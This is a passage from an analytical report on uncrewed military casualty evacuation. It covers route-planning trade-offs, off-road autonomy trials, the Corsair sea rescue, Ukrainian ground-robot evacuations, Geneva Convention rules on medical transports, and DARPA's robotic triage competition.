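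The table gives every death equal weight, which is a choice. With two crew members aboard, the direct road again becomes the better route if the objective function gives a crew member's death less than 0.45 times the weight of the casualty's. Few officers would openly defend such a weighting, but a programmer could produce the same effect by leaving the crew out of the formula.

Losing the vehicle matters too. With no crew aboard, the covered road becomes the better choice if that loss is weighted at about 0.9 of a death. A weight that high may be reasonable if the unit has only one vehicle and other casualties are waiting, because it then represents the people the vehicle could still save. Someone at headquarters may know about them, but software planning a single trip can't account for them unless a person enters that information.

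Bystanders can change the choice of route in the same way. Suppose the direct road passes through a village and the covered road is uninhabited. If an attack that destroys the vehicle in the village would also kill more than 0.6 bystanders on average, the covered road causes fewer deaths even if the vehicle has no crew. The choice depends on whether the objective function counts bystanders.

Medical estimates affect the choice of route as much as moral weights do. If the casualty's risk of dying is below about 0.44 per cent a minute, the covered road is better even for an uncrewed vehicle. A medic's guess about blood loss could therefore decide which road the vehicle takes, although the operator might see only the chosen route on a map.

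### Off-road trials

A planned route is useful only if the vehicle can drive it. DARPA started its RACER programme in 2021 to develop off-road autonomy, aiming for sensors, vehicle mechanics and safety to limit speed instead of software. The first-phase target was an average of 18 kilometres per hour with at most one human intervention every 2 kilometres. Army Technology reported that one experiment in 2023 included more than 55 driverless runs of about 6 to 18 kilometres, at up to 40 kilometres per hour.

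DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes a later and harder test of adaptation. Two teams ran uncrewed vehicles across Texan training areas that the teams had never visited, without practice runs or earlier sensor data from the site. The vehicles drove more than 240 kilometres in total and performed as well at night as by day. A separate 12-ton tracked vehicle followed a set route, which is closer to automation than to autonomy. The programme was then only starting to develop software for tactical planning, so the distances show progress in driving over rough ground, not in avoiding an enemy.

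By late 2025, soldiers were using the vehicles in exercises. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes a mine-clearing demonstration in October and a mock battle in November, in which a cavalry unit playing the enemy used the vehicles for reconnaissance. DARPA says retraining the software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. It doesn't report distances, speeds or intervention counts for either event.

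Overland AI (2026), a company that grew out of research for RACER, describes a month-long exercise with a US Army brigade. On one trip, soldiers used a second autonomous vehicle as a decoy to protect the one carrying supplies to a sniper team. The company says its vehicles cut resupply times by about half, but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison.

| Trial | Distance | Speed | Human interventions |
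|---|---|---|---|
| RACER, late 2023, from DARPA | Over 30 runs of 5 to 16 km | Up to 48 km/h | Not reported |
| US Army exercise, 2026, from Overland AI | 8 km resupply trip and 12 km command-post move | Not reported | Not reported |
| Winter course, 2026, from Triest and colleagues | About 1.4 km per method | Average of 16 to 19 km/h | 1 to 4 per method |

The shortest trial is the most informative because it reports how often people had to help. Triest and colleagues compared four versions of their software on a snowy course with vegetation and man-made obstacles. Only the version that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes avoided every collision. It steered around traffic cones, which had not appeared in its training data, while a version that used average outcomes planned a path straight through them.

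The paper's summary claims 80 per cent fewer navigation errors when the cautious setting is combined with software that fills in unseen terrain. Interventions fell from four to one, which is 75 per cent, and the reduction reaches 80 per cent only if the earlier version's one collision is counted twice. With so few events, one chance encounter with a bush could change the ranking. Even the best version needed one intervention in 1.4 kilometres, more often than RACER's first-phase target allowed, though the snow made the course harder.

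Intervention counts also depend on how an intervention is defined. In that trial, the safety operator stepped in only when a collision looked imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), which tested an all-terrain vehicle on five courses, also counts an intervention when the vehicle commits to a route it can leave only by doubling back. The second definition suits evacuation better, since the delay from a dead end can kill a casualty even if the vehicle is undamaged.

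Companies have less reason to publish such counts. Chip.pl's *Sześć kół, wojskowe rakiety i ani jednego kierowcy* (2026) notes that, for a recent demonstration with a six-wheeled vehicle, Overland AI did not disclose the route's length, the weight of the load, the location or whether a safety operator stood by.

### When the cost map is wrong

The best route on an old threat map may lead into a new ambush. In the simulation by Oerlemans and colleagues, a vehicle that kept its original route accumulated about eight times the exposure of one whose route was planned with every threat known in advance. When drones updated the map and software replanned the route, the figure fell to about 1.4 times. The researchers had placed at least three hidden threats on every initial route, so a fixed route was bound to do badly. The simulation is convincing evidence that replanning reduces exposure, but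 the size of the reduction depends on that design.

Scouting also takes time. Three drones found only about half of the most important threats before the vehicle reached them. Surveying the whole area first with a single drone almost eliminated exposure to hidden threats but took 54 minutes. In the two-road example, the casualty would have a 42 per cent chance of dying during that wait.

Small errors in the threat map can reverse a close decision. With two crew members aboard, the covered road is better only if the chance of losing the vehicle on it is below about 9 per cent. A single new firing position could raise that chance from 5 per cent to more than 9 per cent.

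Jammed satellite navigation causes a different error, because the vehicle can no longer locate itself exactly on the map. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) reports a full-scale trial at 18 kilometres per hour that relied on satellite and inertial positioning accurate to about 4 centimetres, with the terrain and obstacles known in advance. That was a fair test of vehicle control, but jamming and fresh shell craters would remove both advantages. The RACER programme, by contrast, assumes satellite navigation is unreliable or unavailable, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*.

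Cameras and laser scanners help a vehicle avoid rocks and trees without satellite signals. They help less with an enemy's field of view or a buried minefield, which may appear only on the threat map. If the vehicle's position estimate drifts by 100 metres, it can avoid every visible obstacle and still enter a minefield.

Predictability is a problem even when the map is accurate. A program with the same map and weights will keep choosing the same road, and an enemy who knows the terrain can work out which one. The closest experimental evidence comes from *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested plans written by language models against a simulated opponent that predicted where important vehicles would go. This opponent suppressed the vehicles 31.8 per cent more than one that followed fixed rules. The experiment did not isolate the effect of always taking the best-scoring route,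 but it suggests that predictable movement puts vehicles at greater risk.

Choosing a road at random can reduce the casualty's risk of death. Suppose the enemy can watch only one of the two roads, and that watching a road raises the chance of losing the vehicle there by 25 percentage points. If an uncrewed vehicle always takes the direct road, the enemy will watch it, and the casualty's chance of death rises to 51 per cent. If the vehicle always takes the covered road, the chance of death is 55 per cent. If the software picks at random, with a 44 per cent chance of taking the direct road, the casualty's chance of death is also 44 per cent, whichever road the enemy watches. The drawback is that if the casualty dies, an officer has the harder task of telling the family that the road was chosen by chance.

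Route-planning software can leave civilians out of its calculations. The objective functions in ARGUS and in the simulation by Oerlemans and colleagues include travel time and danger to the vehicle, but have no separate term for danger to other people. They therefore rate a road past a crowded clinic the same as an empty road with the same surface and threats. An armed force could bar the software from such roads or add a penalty for using them. Either approach would require current information about where civilians are, and a family sheltering in a barn may not appear in any database.

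### Before and after the radio link fails

While the radio link works, an operator can reject a bad route, and reports from drones or other units can update the vehicle's threat map. In the ARGUS field demonstration, which had such a link, the software exported a route to the control program of a remotely operated vehicle, so people could inspect the route and correct the driving.

If the link fails, the vehicle loses both the operator's judgement and the latest intelligence. Its threat map becomes outdated, and nobody can correct the resulting errors. Remote operation, the method used in the 64-kilometre Ukrainian rescue, also fails without a link, which is why Overland AI presents autonomy as a way to reduce dependence on communications.

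Someone has to decide beforehand what the vehicle does when this happens. It can stop and wait, turn back, continue along the last approved route, or plan a new one. Continuing limits the machine to a road that a person has seen, even if conditions have changed. If it plans a new route, no one has checked whether that route passes a village or a place that local troops know to be mined.

Stopping may be the deadliest choice for the casualty, even though it can look cautious. Suppose the danger is spread evenly along the direct road and the link fails halfway. If the uncrewed vehicle continues at once, the casualty has a 17 per cent chance of dying on the remaining stretch. If it waits 15 minutes for the link to return and then continues, that chance is 28 per cent, even if nobody attacks the vehicle while it is stopped. But if an unseen ambush gives the vehicle only a 40 per cent chance of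 getting through, continuing at once raises the casualty's chance of dying to 64 per cent. Whoever writes the rule has to guess which situation is more common.

The available tests provide little evidence of how well vehicles choose routes alone. Oerlemans and colleagues assumed that the drones and the vehicle shared information instantly and without loss. In further runs with lost messages, delays and sensor errors, performance fell, although the ranking of the methods stayed broadly the same. Those runs simulated a poor link but not the complete loss of one. In April 2026, Overland AI announced that a prototype for the US Marine Corps had driven over mixed terrain for several hours without human intervention. The company intends the system for places without communications or satellite navigation, but did not say in the announcement whether the demonstration took place under those conditions.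 A more useful test would cut the link partway through a trip, change the threats and compare the vehicle's choices with those of a well-informed operator.

Until such tests exist, commanders can limit what the vehicle may do alone. They can set a maximum detour, list areas to avoid and require it to treat old threat information as less certain. Limits that don't fit the mission can also do harm. If a commander sets the 10 per cent loss limit for a crewed vehicle and forgets to change it for an uncrewed one, the uncrewed vehicle will reject the faster road when it replans without a link, and nobody will be able to overrule it.

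## Recovering people with uncrewed vehicles

In most of the uncrewed rescues that armed forces have publicised, a person steered the vehicle. Even so, these missions show which parts of a rescue a machine can take over and which decisions people still have to make while it carries a wounded person.

### The Corsair rescue near the Strait of Hormuz

Before dawn on 9 June 2026, an American AH-64 Apache attack helicopter went down off the coast of Oman with two aviators aboard. President Trump said Iran had shot it down, while US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, said it was still investigating, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Navy sent a Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed boat made by the Texan company Saronic. It picked up both aviators and carried them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard.

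Accounts of the timing differ. Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026) puts the crash at about 7:30 p.m. US Eastern time and the boat's arrival roughly two hours later. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, puts the crash half an hour earlier. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy’s Saronic Corsair USV Conducts First Drone Rescue at Sea* puts the rescue itself at 7:33 p.m. The accounts agree on "about two hours", but Central Command seems to mean the length of the whole rescue and Nextgov only the wait for the boat.

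Captain Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said the boat was chosen because it was close and capable. Forces News gives the boat's top speed as 35 knots, so if it arrived within two hours, it started at most 70 nautical miles away.

Accounts differ much more on how autonomous the boat was. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), the boat "autonomously located and rescued" the aviators. But military officials told American media that an operator piloted it remotely, Beattie (2026) reports in *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* for the news agency AFP. Kantor (2026), in *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas With No Crew*, describes the boat's route-planning software but says human operators must still guide it.

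People therefore carried out the rescue by remote control. It shows that an uncrewed boat can reach two survivors at sea and carry them to a helicopter without exposing a boat crew, but not that software can find survivors, choose a course to them or judge when it is safe to approach. Autonomy might still help such rescues indirectly. Saronic says a Corsair can loiter at sea by itself for more than 50 days, which makes it more likely that one will be near the next crash.

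The aviators' condition also helped, because a boat without a crew has nobody to pull an unconscious person out of the water. Trump said neither aviator was hurt, and Central Command described them as stable. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told AFP that the drone's role was a surprise, because the Navy uses these boats for surveillance and they aren't necessarily equipped for rescue.

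### The F-15E rescue in Iran

Two months earlier, American forces had recovered another two-person crew by conventional means. Iranian air defences shot down an F-15E fighter, callsign Dude 44, over south-western Iran on 3 April, according to Air Force Times (2026), and the two airmen landed miles apart. Rescuers recovered one that day. They recovered the other on 5 April in a night mission that involved dozens of aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Downed over Iran, A-10 Crashes in Region*, and hundreds of people, according to Stars and Stripes.

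The US Department of War describes a rescue force of 21 aircraft, including A-10 attack planes and HC-130J search aircraft. Two of the force's helicopters took ground fire, and some of the people aboard were injured, according to officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Trump called the launch a hard decision because it put so many people at risk to rescue two.

The drone does not account for the whole difference between two hours and two days. The Apache crew was in the water off Oman, while the F-15E crew was on land inside Iran. Newdick (2026) reports in *Everything We Now Know About The Operation To Rescue The F-15E WSO* that the second airman was bleeding from injuries he suffered when he ejected. Rescuers had to find each man and keep Iranian forces away while he boarded. A drone could replace the aircraft that makes the final pickup, but it would still need most of that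 protection. Even off Oman, the last stage of the rescue used a helicopter.

### Counting robot evacuations in Ukraine

Most of the field evidence on uncrewed evacuation comes from Ukraine, where drones attack almost anything that moves near the front. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has said this "kill zone" can be more than 20 kilometres deep (RBC-Ukraine, *Evacuation under fire*, 2026).

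The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) counts about 112,000 ground-robot missions between January and early September 2026, but it combines evacuations with deliveries of ammunition, food and water. The vast majority are simple supply runs, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to report successes. A count of successes also doesn't show how many robots failed to return.

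Colonel Ihor Plis of Ukraine's Medical Forces Command told the Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026) that robots carry out 0.25 to 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations at the front. Soldiers still bring out most of the wounded on foot or by armoured vehicle, car, quad bike or motorcycle.

Some units publish their own counts. *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* (Kohanets) gives figures from the corps, which claims to use half of the army's ground robots. Auto24 (2026) reports a total for the National Guard, and London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) covers Artan, a special operations unit in military intelligence.

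| Who counted | Period | All robot missions | Evacuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | August 2026 | 25,143 | Not separated |
| Defence ministry | October 2026 | 31,398 | Not separated |
| Medical Forces Command | 2026 | Not given | 0.25–0.3% of all medical evacuations |
| Third Army Corps | Year to June 2026 | Over 18,000 | Over 600 wounded |
| National Guard | 2026, to about June | Not given | Over 100 wounded |
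| Artan | Summer 2026 | Not given | 45 troops |

The Third Army Corps moved about one wounded soldier for every 30 missions. Its count is hard to reconcile with the Medical Forces' percentage, because if robots account for at most 0.3 per cent of evacuations, 600 robot evacuations in a year imply at least 200,000 evacuations in total. The Medical Forces may also be counting sick soldiers and later transfers between medical posts, in which case robots' share of the first and most dangerous stage would be higher. On either figure, not all of the 112,000 missions were rescues.

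### Robots lost, waits and distances

Loss rates are even less certain. Andersson (2026), a Finnish army captain writing in a medical paper, calls reports on these systems' performance scarce and "understandably incomplete". The available figures vary widely and come mostly from individual officers.

A company commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade said in the summer of 2025 that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to a drone and one to an operator's mistake (Small Wars Journal, *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline*, 2025). The missions were not necessarily evacuations. Other accounts are much worse. Plis described a unit that lost five robots in a row on one mission. One early operation used about four robots to bring out a single soldier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, and during one mission about 15 drones attacked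 a single robot.

An officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. At that rate, a unit would have to send five robots, on average, for one to arrive. Losing four empty robots may be acceptable to save a life. But if the way back is as dangerous as the way out, a casualty loaded onto the one that arrives has only a one-in-five chance of getting home. A commander who judges the mission by whether a robot reaches the casualty could load him when he is unlikely to survive the trip back.

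The reported number of attempts and lost robots can depend on the method of counting, as in the 64-kilometre rescue of a soldier who had lain wounded for 33 days. Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory* reports six failed attempts with robots lost, four of them borrowed from neighbouring units, before the seventh succeeded. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026), almost certainly about the same operation, reports eleven attempts and two lost robots. Those two may be the medical battalion's own, which with the four borrowed robots would make six.

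ArmyInform gives the duration as 5 hours and 58 minutes and the average speed as 14 kilometres per hour. At that speed, 64 kilometres would take about 4 hours and 34 minutes. If both figures are right, the robot stood still for almost an hour and a half.

Most journeys are shorter. A crew from the 128th Brigade told Radio Svoboda (2026) that a robot had carried two soldiers around 3 kilometres to a waiting armoured vehicle. By contrast, the Greek site Newsbomb (2026) reported that the First Medical Battalion completed six evacuations in one day with two robots, which together covered about 300 kilometres.

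Wounded soldiers often wait far longer for an evacuation to begin than the journey takes. *In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports waits from hours to more than a month, and *Wounded warriors can wait months for evacuation* (Euromaidan Press) quotes soldiers who say some men wait several months. A faster robot would do little for them if the delay comes from waiting for a gap in the drone attacks.

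Ukrainian units have begun to evacuate people by air. Antena 3's *„Un eveniment istoric”. Ucraina a reușit o premieră mondială* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the 92nd Brigade lifted out a wounded infantryman with a six-rotor bomber drone it had adapted to carry a person, because ground robots could not get through. A regiment uses StarGate, a drone designed for evacuation. The Straits Times' *A Ukrainian army unit pioneered drone evacuations. Now it's scaling up* reports that its first mission took seven days to prepare and a similar one two weeks later took 12 hours.

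Flying shortens the time a casualty spends in danger, but a large drone is easy to see and shoot at. One drone specialist told Euromaidan Press that a Vampire, a heavy Ukrainian bomber drone, now lasts about ten flights, which means a roughly one in ten chance of losing it on each flight. Evacuation drones may do better or worse, but they have flown only a handful of missions, too few to tell.

### How much the machines decide

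People steer these vehicles almost all the time. Kohanets says the Third Army Corps' ground robots are operated remotely, and in the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *Drone interceptor was last year’s innovation. Ukraine has already moved on*, an operator controls an evacuation robot from a console. A pilot also guides StarGate, although the drone can hover and land by itself when the enemy jams its signals.

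The best-documented step towards autonomy is a mission by a National Guard regiment. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports the regiment's claim that a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator intervening. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to help detect obstacles as it drove. People had chosen the route, so this was closer to automation than to autonomy. The soldiers said that evacuations would benefit most from such driving, but they did not describe this mission as an evacuation. None of these Ukrainian accounts describes a robot that brought a casualty home after losing contact with its operator.

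American soldiers in Europe are at an earlier stage. In April and May 2026, troops from the 2nd Cavalry Regiment practised evacuations in Lithuania with UNEX, an amphibious electric robot developed from Ukrainian requirements. TechRadar's *Addressing one of the most dangerous missions in ground combat* (2026) says that it can climb one-metre obstacles and that soldiers can control it from a distant ground station. In May the same regiment took part in an exercise in which a Flowcopter FC-100 drone carried a test dummy, according to Stars and Stripes. Neither report gives success rates, loading times or the effect of jamming. These trials can teach soldiers the procedure, but a dummy cannot reproduce the bleeding, panic or vomiting of a real casualty lying on their back.

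### Loading, care and stranded robots

An evacuation robot needs someone at the pickup point who can put the casualty on board. In the 3-kilometre case from the 128th Brigade, one of the two soldiers was badly hurt, and the other was just fit enough to help him onto the robot. A robot may be unable to help a man who is alone and unconscious, even if it stops beside him. The brigade now teaches recruits how to load casualties onto robots, because soldiers under fire are often too agitated to work it out.

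Most of the vehicles are cargo carriers with metal boxes that are better suited to ammunition than to people. Andrei Kushniarou, a Ukrainian battalion commander, told Euromaidan Press that a soldier with an injured leg may be unable to raise it in the box, and that one lying on his back can choke if he vomits. Two of Kushniarou's men are too big to fit. According to Plis, most robots carry the casualty in the open, and some wounded men have had to shoot at drones themselves.

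Manufacturers have started to build armoured capsules for wounded soldiers. The maker of one model says it has ventilation, heating, two-way audio and a door that opens from inside (Euromaidan Press, *This Ukrainian 344-kg armored capsule keeps wounded soldier in constant contact*). In December 2025, a soldier inside a robotic evacuation capsule survived a direct hit from a drone. But the 344-kilogram model is heavier than some smaller robots are rated to carry, and an unconscious soldier could not open its door from inside.

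Nobody treats a casualty while an uncrewed vehicle is carrying him. A soldier with a tourniquet high on the thigh may lose the whole leg if he rides for hours with it in place, whereas medics in an armoured vehicle could loosen or move it. Some units reduce this problem by treating the casualty before he leaves. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a soldier who received more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot took him 14 kilometres. That still requires someone at the position who can give a transfusion.

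For this reason, Ukraine's Medical Forces do not regard robots as a replacement for ambulances. Their deputy commander, Colonel Serhii Tolkachov, told Glavcom that armoured vehicles with medics remain the first choice when the risk is acceptable. He said the Medical Forces judge a robot mission mainly by whether the casualty gets out of danger and reaches the next stage, while for an armoured vehicle they also assess the time taken and the casualty's condition on arrival. The simpler test makes sense when the alternative is leaving the casualty behind. But it counts a mission as a full success even if the casualty loses a leg on the way, so planning software trained on those records would not learn to prefer faster evacuations.

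Purchasing decisions can turn evacuation by robot from a last resort into the usual method. 24 Kanal (2026) reports that Ukraine contracted for tens of thousands of ground robots in 2026 but signed almost no new contracts for armoured evacuation vehicles. Units without an ambulance may have to use robots even when the road is quiet enough to drive one.

The worst failure comes after the casualty is loaded, when a robot that loses its link, gets stuck or is hit can leave him exposed where his comrades may be unable to reach him. Operators try to prevent this by using several parallel control channels and moving the robot into cover when they expect communications to fail. Craters, fallen trees and mud can still stop it. In August 2026 Russian drones struck a robot that was carrying two wounded soldiers, and their company commander drove out by car to fetch them, so a human rescuer still faced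 the danger.

### Who decides to launch, abort or abandon

In all these cases a person decided whether to go. In one evacuation Mezha describes, a commander sent the robot with the wounded soldier's consent. The spokesperson for StarGate's manufacturer said the choice is "up to the soldiers themselves". An unconscious soldier can't consent, so a commander has to judge for him whether a dangerous ride is better than waiting, possibly for weeks.

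The more rescuers this decision endangers, the more senior the person who makes it seems to be. Trump described the F-15E launch as his own decision. Sending an empty robot risks no one at first, so a junior commander can reasonably approve it. But a refusal may leave little trace. An inquiry can examine a robot that hit a mine, whereas if nobody sends one, there may be no route log, video or written reason. Armed forces could correct this by recording every evacuation request and the reason for any refusal, just as they record completed missions.

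In practice, the operator watches the video, notices when the signal weakens and decides whether to abort the journey. Turning back is easy while the robot is empty. Once the casualty is aboard, stopping, returning to his position and continuing all put him at risk, and the operator may have only seconds to choose. Maksym Shtrul, who commands a Ukrainian medical company, describes a supporting team in which a specialist prepares the route, a medic stays in contact with the casualty and engineers are on call for breakdowns. If the medic hears that the man is getting worse, the robot may stop near another Ukrainian position so that someone there can treat him.

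Abandoning a rescue is a commander's decision, because it means weighing one casualty against the people and machines that further attempts would use up. In the 64-kilometre case, the command kept trying after many failures, and the soldier lived. Rescues that commanders abandon rarely make the news, so the published record makes persistence look more successful than it is.

This decision is hardest when a robot is stranded with a casualty inside, but commanders can settle much of it before the robot leaves. They can name who will go out, keep a second robot ready, and tell the casualty whether to stay in the capsule or crawl to cover if the link fails. Without such a plan, the decision is left to whoever is nearest and most willing to take the risk, as seems to have happened in August.

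### The duty to search for and collect the wounded

Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to a conflict to search for and collect the wounded and sick, including the enemy's. They must take all possible measures to do so without delay, at all times and particularly after an engagement. The article also calls on them to arrange a local truce, whenever circumstances permit, to remove the wounded. Article 18 of the Second Convention sets a similar duty at sea after each engagement and adds the shipwrecked, which would include aircrew in the water after a crash.

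The duty is to make an effort, not to succeed. What is "possible" depends on the danger, the forces available and other demands of the fighting, so the Convention does not require a commander to send a crew to near-certain death. Robots change that assessment. A commander who could once say that nobody could reach the casualty alive may now have to explain why the unit's robot was left behind or used to deliver ammunition instead.

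Plis says that Ukrainian units often combine evacuations with supply runs and that a casualty may wait several days for one. The delay is consistent with Article 15 if no robot could have travelled earlier, but it is much harder to defend if robots were making the trip every night and had no room for the casualty on the way back.

Article 15 does not cover everyone a rescue force might want to recover. An uninjured pilot hiding on land is neither wounded nor sick, so the decision to fetch him depends on national policy and loyalty. The second F-15E airman was injured, so the article covered him. The Fourth Convention sets a weaker rule for civilians, requiring each party, as far as military considerations allow, to facilitate steps to help people exposed to grave danger. Military Times (2026) reports that in April 2026 Ukrainian soldiers sent a robot for a 77-year-old woman who was walking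 out of the fighting near Lyman.

### Can an ammunition robot be a medical transport?

Article 35 of the First Convention requires the parties to respect and protect transports of the wounded and of medical equipment. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which binds both Ukraine and Russia, defines a medical transport more exactly, as one assigned exclusively to medical transportation and controlled by a competent authority of one of the parties. The assignment can be temporary if the vehicle does only medical work throughout that period. The definition does not require a medic or a driver on board, so an uncrewed robot can qualify.

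A robot that a medical battalion uses only to carry casualties should therefore qualify. Its protection comes from its medical function, and the red cross or red crescent only helps the enemy recognise it. Carrying the casualty's own rifle and ammunition does not end that protection. Using the robot outside its medical role to harm the enemy, for example by passing pictures from its navigation cameras to the artillery, would end it, after a warning where appropriate.

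The enemy may lawfully attack a robot that is carrying ammunition forward, even if its operator intends to bring back a casualty on the return trip. Marking the robot with a red cross on the way out would be a serious misuse of the emblem.

The return journey is less clear. One could argue that a temporary assignment begins once soldiers have unloaded the last crate and the commander orders the robot to carry only the wounded man. The Protocol sets no minimum length for such an assignment. One could also argue that the robot has one continuous supply task and uses its empty space on the way home. The second reading better fits the practice Plis describes, because the need for ammunition determines when the robot travels. The robot also remains military equipment that its owners intend to load with ammunition again the next night.

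An armed force that wants protection for the return leg would need to separate it properly from the outbound military trip. It could put a medical officer in control from the moment of loading, remove all military cargo, only then display the emblem, and record the change. Even so, an enemy drone pilot who watched the same robot deliver mines an hour earlier might not believe the emblem. Where the enemy deliberately targets medical vehicles, which happens according to Andersson's paper, a unit may prefer camouflage, making the robot even less likely to be recognised as medical.

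A wounded soldier is protected even when the vehicle carrying him is not. The enemy may not target him as long as he refrains from hostile acts, so a pilot who can see a casualty on the vehicle can't treat it as if it carried only cargo. Lawyers disagree about how far his presence limits an attack on the vehicle, because the Protocol's rule against excessive incidental harm mentions only civilians. The men who shoot at drones from the vehicle may be defending themselves against an unlawful attack, but the pilot may see them as soldiers who are still fighting.

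Ukraine has to apply the same test to Russian robots. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them between January and 23 November 2026, and notes that such machines may carry ammunition, food or wounded people. The total doesn't show what each robot was carrying, but units sent video of every strike to specialists for verification, and those specialists could also check whether anyone was lying on the robot.

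Evacuation by air faces stricter rules. Over the contact zone, where the opposing ground forces meet, the Protocol fully protects medical aircraft only if the two sides have agreed on the flight. Without an agreement, the aircraft flies at its own risk, though the enemy must respect it once they recognise it as medical. Medical aircraft also may not search for the wounded there unless the enemy has agreed. Without that consent, a drone that used its camera to find a missing soldier before lifting him out could lose its claim to protection, even if it never carried a weapon.

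## Deciding who is rescued or treated first

When one evacuation robot has to serve two wounded soldiers, somebody must decide which one it carries first. This is triage, which DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* describes as quickly assessing patients to establish who needs care soonest. Medics commonly sort casualties into those who need treatment at once, those who can wait, those with minor injuries and those unlikely to survive with the help available. The last group exists because, when help is short, triage also considers who is likely to benefit.

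Under the Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *MCI Transport Priority Guidelines*, civilian ambulance crews should pick out, among patients already labelled "Immediate", those who have the most life-threatening injuries and would gain most from rapid care. The most severely injured patients are often also those who would gain most, but when they are not, crews cannot follow both criteria.

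A machine can estimate each casualty's condition from sensors and, as a separate task, rank the casualties by a rule. A doctor can later check whether the estimates were right, but no examination can show whether the rule was.

### Estimating a casualty's condition

DARPA's Triage Challenge, a three-year competition that ended in November 2026, mainly tested how well machines estimate casualties' condition. In one branch, teams wrote algorithms that look for physiological signs that a patient will need a life-saving intervention. DARPA's *Data Competition* set thresholds in 2025 for sensitivity (the share of patients in need whom the algorithm flags), specificity (the share of other patients it does not flag) and how early the warning comes. In the other branch, robots and drones had to find and assess people without touching them.

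Visible wounds can mislead both people and cameras. In *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, Tucker (2026) describes a rehearsal in which a medic was about to put a tourniquet on a manikin's severed arm when blood burst from its thigh. Robots therefore check for several signs at once. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a system that combines the results of several perception programs in a model of how injuries and signs are related, so it can still assess a casualty when some signs are missing.

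Suppose one casualty in five is bleeding severely, and a camera reports blood on 80 per cent of severe bleeders and 10 per cent of everyone else. A report of blood raises the probability of severe bleeding from 20 to 67 per cent. If rapid breathing is three times as common among severe bleeders, and the two signs are independent within each group, detecting both raises the probability to 86 per cent. If smoke blocks the camera, rapid breathing alone raises the probability from 20 to 43 per cent. These figures depend on the assumed rates, which may differ between a car crash and an artillery strike.

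*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes field tests with 20 simulated casualties, in which scoring rewarded speed as well as accuracy. A correct report of severe bleeding earned four points within a "golden window", when treatment is likely to prevent death, and two points after it.

The 2026 final had separate tests for finding casualties within 15 minutes, identifying the severely injured within five, assessing injuries in detail and measuring vital signs. Teams lost points for false alarms in the first two. In another test, where machines worked with medics, half of the basic score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and first assessed casualties, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*. Evacuation decisions counted for 30 per cent, and the share of severely injured people medics treated in time counted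 for 20 per cent. Teams earned 15 extra points if their machines operated autonomously for at least 60 per cent of the run.

Herschbach's *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (2026) reports that RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million first prize. Its drones searched open ground while robot dogs entered buildings, and medics saw the casualties as colour-coded pins on a tablet. UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, relaying an Ars Technica report, says RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half. The team also identified three people who seemed stable at first but were deteriorating from simulated internal bleeding.

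Most of that advantage came from finding people, so it doesn't show that the machines judged a casualty's condition better than a medic at the casualty's side would have. The system also wasn't fully autonomous. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) reports that the team used manual control for almost 40 per cent of each run, just within the limit for the autonomy bonus.

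The casualties were volunteers with painted wounds. The organisers warmed the fake blood so that, on a thermal camera, it would appear to cool on the ground much as real blood does. UA.News reports that DARPA's programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, still wants to check the teams' models on data from real trauma patients. Performance also varied between simulations. DART, the runner-up in the 2025 event, scored 536 points in one scenario and 192 in the other, according to DARPA.

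How well a robot can measure a pulse from a distance depends on the conditions. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and software can calculate the heart rate from the rhythm of those changes. Another competing team tested this method on volunteers who moved, lay at different angles or covered their chests with their arms, and judged it unsuitable for its system (*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, 2025). RoboScout won the prize for vital signs with the same basic idea, but its robot dogs pointed an arm-mounted camera at the casualty's forehead and cheeks. That may be impossible if the casualty is face down or covered in mud.

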